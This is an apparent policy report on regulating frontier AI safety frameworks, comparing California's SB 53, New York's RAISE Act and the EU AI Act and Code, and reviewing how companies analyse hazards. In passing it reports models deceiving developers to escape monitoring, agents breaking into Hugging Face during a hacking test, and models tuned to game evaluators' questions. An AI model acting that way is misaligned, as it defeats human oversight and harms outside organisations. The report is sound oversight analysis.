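Another option is to make developers get permission before they release a model. Officials could then act before anyone was hurt, and if the evidence was poor, the company would have to wait. Schuett and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that developers might have to submit a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Coglianese and Crum would also consider requiring approval of a firm's management plan where an AI tool had a bad record.

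Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators have the most reason to get involved early when it is hard to say in advance what makes a plan acceptable, or when firms might treat planning as mere paperwork. Both conditions seem to apply to frontier AI. The usual objection is cost, especially since regulators still have to inspect firms after approving their plans. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance. The United States did not, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the American agency's lack of resources. With so few frontier developers, the number of applications would be manageable, though each might take a lot of expertise to assess.

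Approval at release comes too late for some hazards. A thief could steal the model before release, or the model could cause harm while the company was using it internally. Approval also doesn't solve the information problem. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, officials must either refuse permission or accept an argument they cannot check.

Under liability, officials have much less to do in advance, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays if it causes harm. A general duty of care also doesn't go out of date when training methods change. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which included certain events causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's failure to comply caused such a harm.

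Bankruptcy weakens this threat, as it does for any macro-ends rule, and so can the difficulty of proving who caused the harm. Coglianese and Lazer note that food companies take too few precautions partly because contamination is difficult to trace to a particular plant. It could be just as difficult to establish how much a chatbot contributed to an attack, particularly if the attacker also used textbooks and other models.

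The options differ in when officials or courts step in and in what they have to decide.

| Approach | When they step in | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed technical rule | At an inspection | Did the company do the specified thing? |
| Management-system rule | At an audit or inspection | Is the company's analysis sound, and does it follow its plan? |
| Principle under close oversight | At any time | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
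| Approval | Before release | Does the evidence show that the model is safe enough? |
| Liability | Usually after harm | Did the company cause the harm, and did it take reasonable care? |

A government can combine these approaches. Senate Bill 1047 paired safety plans with a duty of care, and a written hazard analysis could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless.

### How a mixed regime would divide the work

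Pipeline regulators already mix fixed rules with management-system rules. According to the National Academies committee, corrosion is well understood and affects steel pipes everywhere. A low-voltage electric current prevents it, so American and Canadian regulators have a fixed rule that requires operators to install equipment to supply the current.

Damage from digging is more complicated, because a pipe under a farm faces different dangers from one beside a housing estate. American pipeline operators must all take part in a "call before you dig" system, but each must also write its own damage prevention programme. Similarly, operators of offshore oil platforms must follow specific rules for familiar hazards and run a management system for the rest.

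The duty to report on frontier AI models is ready to become a fixed rule. The law could require developers to file a standard form for every new model, stating its intended uses, the dangerous capabilities they tested for, how they tested and what they found. Schuett and colleagues think regulators already know fairly well what categories of information they need. Many developers publish similar documents, but if the law is vague, they may leave things out to protect commercial secrets. An inspector could easily see whether a section was missing, although checking that the answers were true would take more work.

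Tests for dangerous capabilities are not ready to be made compulsory. A rule might require developers to ask a model 200 questions about virology and withhold it if it answered more than 60 per cent correctly. A company that tested its model without tools might report a score of 50 per cent, while the same model might score 75 per cent with a search tool, better instructions and more time to think. The regulator could specify the tools and the thinking time, but developers would soon have better tools, and the best set-up for one company's model might not suit another's. Schuett and colleagues also found that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards a given capability should require.

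For now, this duty belongs in the management system. The developer would choose a test, explain why it believed the test had drawn out the model's full abilities, and repeat it when the model or its tools changed. Inspectors would then have to judge that reasoning.

Some duties could be split, with a fixed rule covering only part of them. Software companies have long handled reports of ordinary security flaws, so a rule could protect researchers who report such flaws and let them publish after a fixed number of days. The same deadline could be dangerous for a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, because the developer may not know how to fix it and publication might help attackers more than defenders.

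The division would change as knowledge improved. Coglianese and Lazer warn that regulators can be tempted to make planning requirements so specific that firms lose the flexibility that justified them. Before turning the virology test into a fixed rule, a regulator would need good evidence that the score predicted real danger and that one way of running the test worked for every developer's models. It would also need the ability to change the rule before the test became obsolete.

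## What do current laws require of safety frameworks?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bear on safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now uses much of California's text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets wider duties for the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

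All three laws let the company design its own plan. They differ most over what happens if the plan is bad. California can penalise a company that breaks its plan, but SB 53 does not make anyone responsible for judging whether the plan is good enough. The European Commission can assess the risk itself and, in a serious case, tell the company to withdraw the model.

The table below compares the main provisions. The California column follows the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The account of the Code follows *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the official document.

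| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds | Companies that sign the Code and have a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What it must contain | The company's approach to ten topics | Largely California's list | Criteria for acceptable risk, planned safeguards, points at which to test, forecasts and responsibilities |
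| What officials judge | Whether it exists, covers the topics and is followed | Much the same, but a new office can make rules | Also whether the company manages the risk adequately |
| What the company reports | A report on each new model; summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports on models; critical incidents within 72 hours | The full framework; a report on each model; serious incidents "without undue delay" |
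| Powers of entry or information | None in the act itself | The new office and the attorney general share enforcement | Demand documents and test models; enter premises only to inspect certain AI systems |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which companies the laws cover

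SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the vetoed Senate Bill 1047. Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, counts toward the threshold, but computing used for reasoning when someone runs the model does not.

Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report about it and tell the state about critical incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write a safety framework. A start-up that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money on training but had few customers would not have to write one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a test based on annual spending on AI research and development, which would cover such a start-up. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend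 each year whether to update these definitions.

New York's original bill covered models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that legislators adopted the $500 million revenue test at the same time. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

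The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they wrote it for about five to fifteen companies. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests based on what models can do. Although the Act defines systemic risk by the abilities of the most advanced models, a company well behind the frontier could have to follow a chapter that the drafters did not intend for such companies.

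The laws also cover different harms. California law defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. EU law defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of victims.

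### What a framework must contain

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of the model's weights, the use of outside assessors, incident response, internal governance, and when to update the framework. The company must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

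The act specifies very little about what the answers should be. It allows a company to set several thresholds without specifying where any of them should lie. The company must describe how it uses outside assessors but need not hire any, and unlike Illinois law, the act does not require an outside audit. Nor does it require the company to state conditions for stopping. The closest requirement is to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

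OSHA's process safety rule is stricter than California's law about how companies analyze hazards. Unlike a chemical plant, a frontier developer in California can choose a method that no other company uses and staff the analysis team as it likes, provided that it follows its own framework.

The Code's requirements are closer to a hazard analysis. A company that signs it must identify the systemic risks from its model, develop scenarios for how each could cause harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must do all this before the model goes on the market, and run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. The tests must include open-ended exploration as well as fixed questions, because fixed questions can only reveal abilities that someone thought to ask about.

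The framework must then state how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For most risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. Unlike California's list, these forecasts give officials some warning.

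The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose its tests suggest that a model is just below the tier at which it could help a novice make a known toxin. The company must allow for the chance that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, that the model will improve after the test, or that users will get around the filters. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. A company may also express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", so two companies could rate the same model differently and both use an allowed format.

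Even the Code's more specific requirements can need interpretation. The framework must specify who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and the Code divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for this measure, on the grounds that it needed the most clarification of the three measures on responsibility.

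### Following a plan and having a good one

Suppose two companies each have a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. In their safety frameworks, Company A promises not to release such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards, while Company B promises that a committee will look at the test results and consider whether more safeguards are appropriate.

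Company A's testers find two holes. Engineers fix both, but the company is behind schedule and skips the final round of testing. Company B's committee meets for an hour, considers the matter and adds nothing. Both companies release their models.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but it sets no maximum level of danger. If company A fails to comply with its own framework and company B does exactly what it promised, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, even though B's model may well be more dangerous. The act therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker, vaguer promises that are harder to break.

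California's legislature was fairly open about this in the act's opening section, which gives the intent as "to create more transparency" and adds that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The act imposes no general duty to take that care, though Senate Bill 1047 would have. One provision goes beyond the plan and prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so B couldn't announce that its safeguards were strong if its own tests showed otherwise. But a statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable in the circumstances, and B could also avoid breaking the rule by saying less about its safeguards.

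B would have more trouble under the Code, which allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Before release, B would have to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification of that judgement and a description of the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An hour's discussion is unlikely to produce a justification that would convince a careful reader.

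A would also breach its commitments in the EU, since signatories must implement their frameworks. Each signatory must also do its own assessment, at least once a year, of whether it has followed its framework, the reasons for any lapse, and whether the framework suits the risks.

A duty to keep risk acceptable also depends on who decides what is acceptable. Under the Code, the company writes the criteria and applies them. Neither the Code nor OSHA's rule sets a maximum probability of a catastrophe, but the Code, unlike OSHA's rule, requires the company to justify its criteria to an authority that can disagree. In practice, this resembles the principle under close oversight that Schuett and colleagues proposed, and it depends just as heavily on officials who can judge the company's argument.

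Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets four duties: to evaluate the model, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", to report serious incidents, and to secure the model. It doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable. That test comes from the Code, which companies are free not to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission still judges whether those means are adequate, but the standard is harder to predict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than non-signatories.

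New York's law is harder to classify because its framework duties follow California's, but the final act also gives rule-making authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might use that authority to make some of the ten topics more specific. For example, requiring every framework to include conditions for stopping would bring New York closer to judging the plan itself.

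### When the company rewrites the plan

A duty to follow a safety plan does little to constrain a developer that can freely change the plan. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework, previously included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

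A reasonable argument for this change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause may make nobody safer. But the pledge now depends on competition as well as safeguards, so a model with the same abilities and the same weak safeguards could have required a pause in January but not in March.

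SB 53 was already in force by then. It binds a company to its published frontier AI framework, which may differ from its voluntary policy. Even if the framework contained a similar pledge, the company could lawfully remove it. After a material change, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification. From then on, the state can enforce only the new version.

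California's timing requirement is also weaker than the one for chemical plants. Management-of-change rules required the resin plant to review the higher temperature before it ran the first hot batch. A developer in California could change its framework on the first of the month, release a model under the new terms on the tenth, and publish its reasons for the change on the thirtieth.

Requiring companies to publish and explain changes to their frameworks still has some value. Journalists noticed Anthropic's rewrite at once, and a company that has to give reasons for dropping a promise may decide to keep it. A ban on weakening frameworks would discourage companies from adopting strict safeguards, because they could never remove one that turned out to be useless. But California's act doesn't distinguish between removing a useless safeguard and dropping a useful one.

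A signatory to the EU Code would face more obstacles. It must explain each change in a log, keep the framework at least at the state of the art, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. More importantly, deleting the pledge would not remove its duty to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The company could try to loosen its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify the new criteria too. A competitor's imminent release of something similar would explain why the company wants to go ahead, but not obviously why the risk is acceptable.

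Under the Code, a company need not follow the chapter's security measures for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

### What companies must report

Most of what California learns about a model comes from documents that the company also publishes. With each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the complete version for five years.

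Risks from internal use are different because the public may not know that the model exists. The company sends a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

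In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody was physically hurt, and on a plain reading, SB 53 would probably not require a report unless the deception clause applied. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to coverage linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OSHA's rule covers near misses, and the Code treats them as a possible reason to reassess a framework, while California leaves them to the company's discretion.

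Employees may fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The drafting chairs of the EU's safety chapter considered European whistleblower protections too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own channel.

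### What officials can demand

SB 53 does not authorize officials to enter a laboratory, demand internal test results or examine a model. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. To show that a company had ignored its framework, the state would need a whistleblower, a revealing public document, or evidence obtained through its general investigative powers or a lawsuit. The company must keep the unredacted framework for five years, but no official might read it in that time.

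New York's law splits enforcement of its provisions between a new office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general, and companies send incident reports to the department, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department has experience with continuing oversight because it already regulates banks and insurers, but it has no such experience with AI laboratories.

The Commission has much stronger powers over models. It can start by requesting documents under *Article 91* of the Act. If these are not enough to assess compliance, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can require access to the model, including its source code.

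*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging that would record what they do. This matters for testing because a company that can see the evaluators' questions can prepare its next model to answer them well.

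Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an urgent case, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided that there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

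The AI Office's powers to enter buildings are more limited. Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, a provision added in 2026, allows its staff to enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. But these inspections cover only AI systems, meaning products built on models, that the AI Office supervises. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, it supervises systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model, or by another company in its corporate group, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A developer's own chatbot would normally qualify, but the model beneath it, considered on its own, comes under the separate powers to demand documents and run tests.

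The premises must also be in the EU. An inspector could visit a developer's office in Dublin to investigate its chatbot, but could not use this article to enter a laboratory in San Francisco and watch engineers test the next model. Employee-level access to the model partly makes up for this limit, but it would not necessarily show whether managers ignored a warning or whether the safety team had time to do its work.

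The fines differ just as much. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could pay up to €600 million for an intentional or negligent breach, including refusing access or giving misleading information. California could fine the same company at most $1 million per violation. That fine alone gives a company that earns $55 million a day little reason to delay a release by a week.

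### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it used them that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests.

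One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These larger numbers therefore reflect copyright and transparency more than safety frameworks. Mätzler adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

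The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead. A company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, although it must not give false information if it replies. For models, however, the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

The Commission did not at first name the companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to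 rely on what the companies told it.

A request for information is an early step, not a finding that a company broke the law. Evaluations of models are expected to follow, according to Mondaq's summary. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations", which suggests that officials are considering closer access than occasional requests for documents would give.

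Enforcement in California is much harder for outsiders to follow. Incident reports and employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries, but only from 1 January 2027. A company could therefore have reported several incidents in the act's first year without the public knowing. New York had no requirements to enforce before that date.

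Federal law could still displace both state acts. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a legislative proposal to override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court or Congress to block the acts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, amid what Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) calls a debate over federal preemption.

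SB 53 addresses part of this conflict. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard and then broke it would also violate California law. Davis Polk describes a similar power for the new office in New York. Both powers cover only incident reports, so if a federal law overrode the state acts without imposing its own framework duty, American developers would be bound mainly by the EU's rules and their voluntary commitments, including those in the White House accord of September 2026.

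## Can hazard analysis be done well enough for frontier AI?

California lets a developer analyse hazards in any way it likes, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for scenarios, tests and estimates of harm. Both approaches rely on a company being able to work out what its model might do. Developers can already do part of this fairly well, mainly testing for dangerous abilities they thought of in advance. They are much worse at finding hazards nobody has listed, estimating how likely a disaster is, and showing that their safeguards are strong enough. Companies could close some of these gaps by copying one another, but other gaps may need methods that don't exist yet.

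### How twelve safety frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. One researcher gave initial scores for the first three groups and another for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency. A company got 0 per cent for ignoring a criterion, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. Tentative phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than firm promises.

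Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8. The last column of the table below gives the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Best promises combined |
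|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Governance has the widest gap between what companies typically promise and the best that any of them offers. Banks have long had risk officers and audit committees, which AI companies could largely copy. Analysis is harder, because even a company that copied every good idea in the industry would score only 39 per cent on it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist.

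The scoring criteria come from a framework that SaferAI itself proposed, so a low score partly reflects how much a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which finished third. The researchers scored only written promises, so they gave no credit for good work that a company hadn't published and didn't mark down promises that it may not keep. A company could also score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was far too high. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

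Bengio and colleagues reviewed a much wider literature and also concluded that safety frameworks do not fully match international risk management standards. They describe the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but say it is uncertain how well they work.

### Listing the hazards

A chemical plant's team knows which substances are on site and uses a HAZOP to examine the equipment section by section. Frontier developers usually start from a short list of dangers they already have in mind. Nine of the twelve companies track two to four risk domains, and most don't explain why they left others out.

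Cohere says it excludes the risk of models acting on their own or copying themselves partly because research on how likely this is remains immature. That is an odd reason to exclude a hazard, since a poorly understood hazard may still be serious. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer exclude a known risk only if scientists agreed that the risk was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would require the developer to write down why.

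Hazards that nobody has listed are a bigger problem. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for promising to look for new kinds of risk, and nine scored zero. OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated programme to do this, so the idea is not impractical.

Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for any danger, including ones nobody has listed. For example, a company might assume that a model can help someone make a weapon only by using knowledge from its training. Testers might then discover that a model able to read very long documents can also use information the user gives it. But red-teaming is not systematic. Bengio and colleagues point out that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has, and that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

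*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the developers that describe how they identify hazards mention workshops, internal discussions and experts' forecasts, but no systematic method. It proposes using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a systematic method that engineers already use in aviation and carmaking. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, including staff, filters and monitoring software. For every instruction on the map, they ask how it could become unsafe and what might cause that.

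STPA can reveal dangers that arise between parts that each work as designed. For example, a filter might let a doubtful request through because its designers expected a human reviewer to catch it, while the reviewer sees only what the filter has flagged. Google tried STPA on the reliability of one of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but the engineers presumably knew fairly well what each component was supposed to do, and nobody can write a comparable specification for everything a frontier model might do.

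### Tracing the causes

Nuclear engineers trace accidents in both directions. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of outside power, and branches on whether each safeguard works, for example whether the diesel generators start and how long the batteries last. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as a dead generator, to its possible causes. Together they show how a small problem could become a disaster.

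Among AI companies, Meta and xAI came closest to this, scoring 41 and 31 per cent for their risk modelling. One of Meta's scenarios has a model break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. Meta names solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional as an ability that would make this possible. xAI published the main steps by which a model could contribute to a biological or chemical attack. No company scored above 10 per cent for promising to update such scenarios with its red teams' findings.

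Engineers can draw much of a power station's fault tree from its blueprints. For a frontier AI model, much of the path to a disaster lies outside the company and depends on an attacker, who can choose another path if the first is blocked. The part inside the model is also hard to see, because developers train the model's abilities instead of designing them one by one.

Drawing the tree also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the system in Japan's nuclear industry encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while carrying on with the formal procedures.

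### Estimating likelihood and severity

OSHA's chemical rule requires only a qualitative evaluation, so a developer that rates a risk as "moderate" is doing roughly what the rule allows a chemical plant to do. The nuclear industry goes further by estimating how often the core might melt. It has long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and engineers can combine these rates using a tree diagram of possible failures.

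No AI company publishes a probability or a severity score for its risk scenarios. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but does not appear to apply it to scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of general types of harm from low to very high.

Companies mostly rely on capability tests instead. Even for these, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI showed that thresholds can be more precise. One of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind made its framework less precise. An earlier version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next referred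 only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

Expert surveys could connect test scores to real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking specialists which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it gave a criminal gang a ten-percentage-point higher chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. Those tasks would become the test. The score would have a clear meaning, but that meaning would depend on the judgement of specialists who have few past cases to learn from. Bengio and colleagues likewise report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging AI risks.

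### Crediting the safeguards

Hazard analysts must also estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. In the resin plant, analysts credited an independent sensor with a much larger reduction than an alarm that relied on the existing sensor.

AI companies are most convincing about information security, where they can use established methods. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its measures against theft, which fill nearly three pages and name particular encryption standards. For safeguards against misuse, the top score was 40 per cent. No company set a firm numerical target for these safeguards, such as a success rate below 1 per cent for attempts to get around its filters. None showed that its safeguards would be good enough at the capability level that triggers them. Only OpenAI and G42 described an outside check on this, and both left it to their own discretion.

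Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches for its most worrying level of misalignment. That may be an honest account of the science, but no one can credit a research project as a safeguard.

Developers can also combine several imperfect safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain that layers of defence can make up for one another's flaws if they are independent. Analysts therefore have to check what the layers have in common. Two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same request, in which case the company should not multiply their failure rates as if the filters were independent.

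### Deciding what risk is acceptable

American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one every 114,000 years of continuous flying. The regulator sets this limit, so airlines and manufacturers cannot choose their own.

None of the twelve AI companies combined a level of harm with a maximum probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

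A company could state a maximum probability now, without a scientific breakthrough, but proving that a model stays below it might require one. Companies may have legal reasons not to state a maximum. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed commitment can expose a company to liability.

Some companies also judge their risk against their competitors'. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses. Each company's reasoning may be sound on its own, but if they all follow it, standards can keep falling without anyone deciding that the total risk is acceptable.

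In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. The European Commission's new powers could provide one for companies that sell in the EU.

### A remedy, and a model that learns to hack

Campos and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. They think a regulator should eventually set this limit through a democratic process, but want companies to state their own in the meantime. The company then chooses a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. It sets paired thresholds on these measures, so that a model that reaches a given level of ability must have safeguards of a given strength. If the company can't make the safeguards strong enough, it stops development until it can.

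Suppose a company releases a model in spring that can find flaws in software but can rarely exploit them. The company then trains a successor to be a better programmer. In autumn, testers find that the new model can break into a business network unaided, although nobody set out to give it that ability. The company's limit is a 1 per cent chance per year that its models enable an attack causing more than $500 million in damage. The analysis might look like this, using invented figures.

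| | Spring model | Autumn model, same safeguards | Autumn model, stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts at misuse per year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of those that cause over $500 million in damage | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected disasters per year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The fourth row is the product of the first three. The spring model just meets the limit. A successful misuse of the autumn model is ten times as likely to cause a disaster, so the company must cut the share of attempts that get through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent before it can release the model.

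The least certain part of the calculation is the 5 per cent figure, which is an estimate. If the true figure is 20 per cent, the expected number of disasters is four times the limit even with the stronger safeguards. Attackers may also try more often once they hear how good the model is. Campos and colleagues accept that linking capabilities to risks in numbers is still difficult. The calculation is nevertheless useful because it shows an outsider which estimate the decision depends on, while an inspector who reads only that the risk is "moderate" has much less to question.

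The company in this example learned of the new ability only after training the model. To avoid this, Campos and colleagues propose that companies do most of the analysis before the main training run. A company would use past trends to predict which thresholds the model might cross, and prepare the safeguards early. During training, it would only have to measure the model's abilities and look for surprises.

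This works only if the company tests often enough to notice a change. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve to set how often it tests by both elapsed time and computing used, while seven scored 10 per cent or less on this point. A company that tests only just before release might use the autumn model in-house for months without knowing what it can do.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

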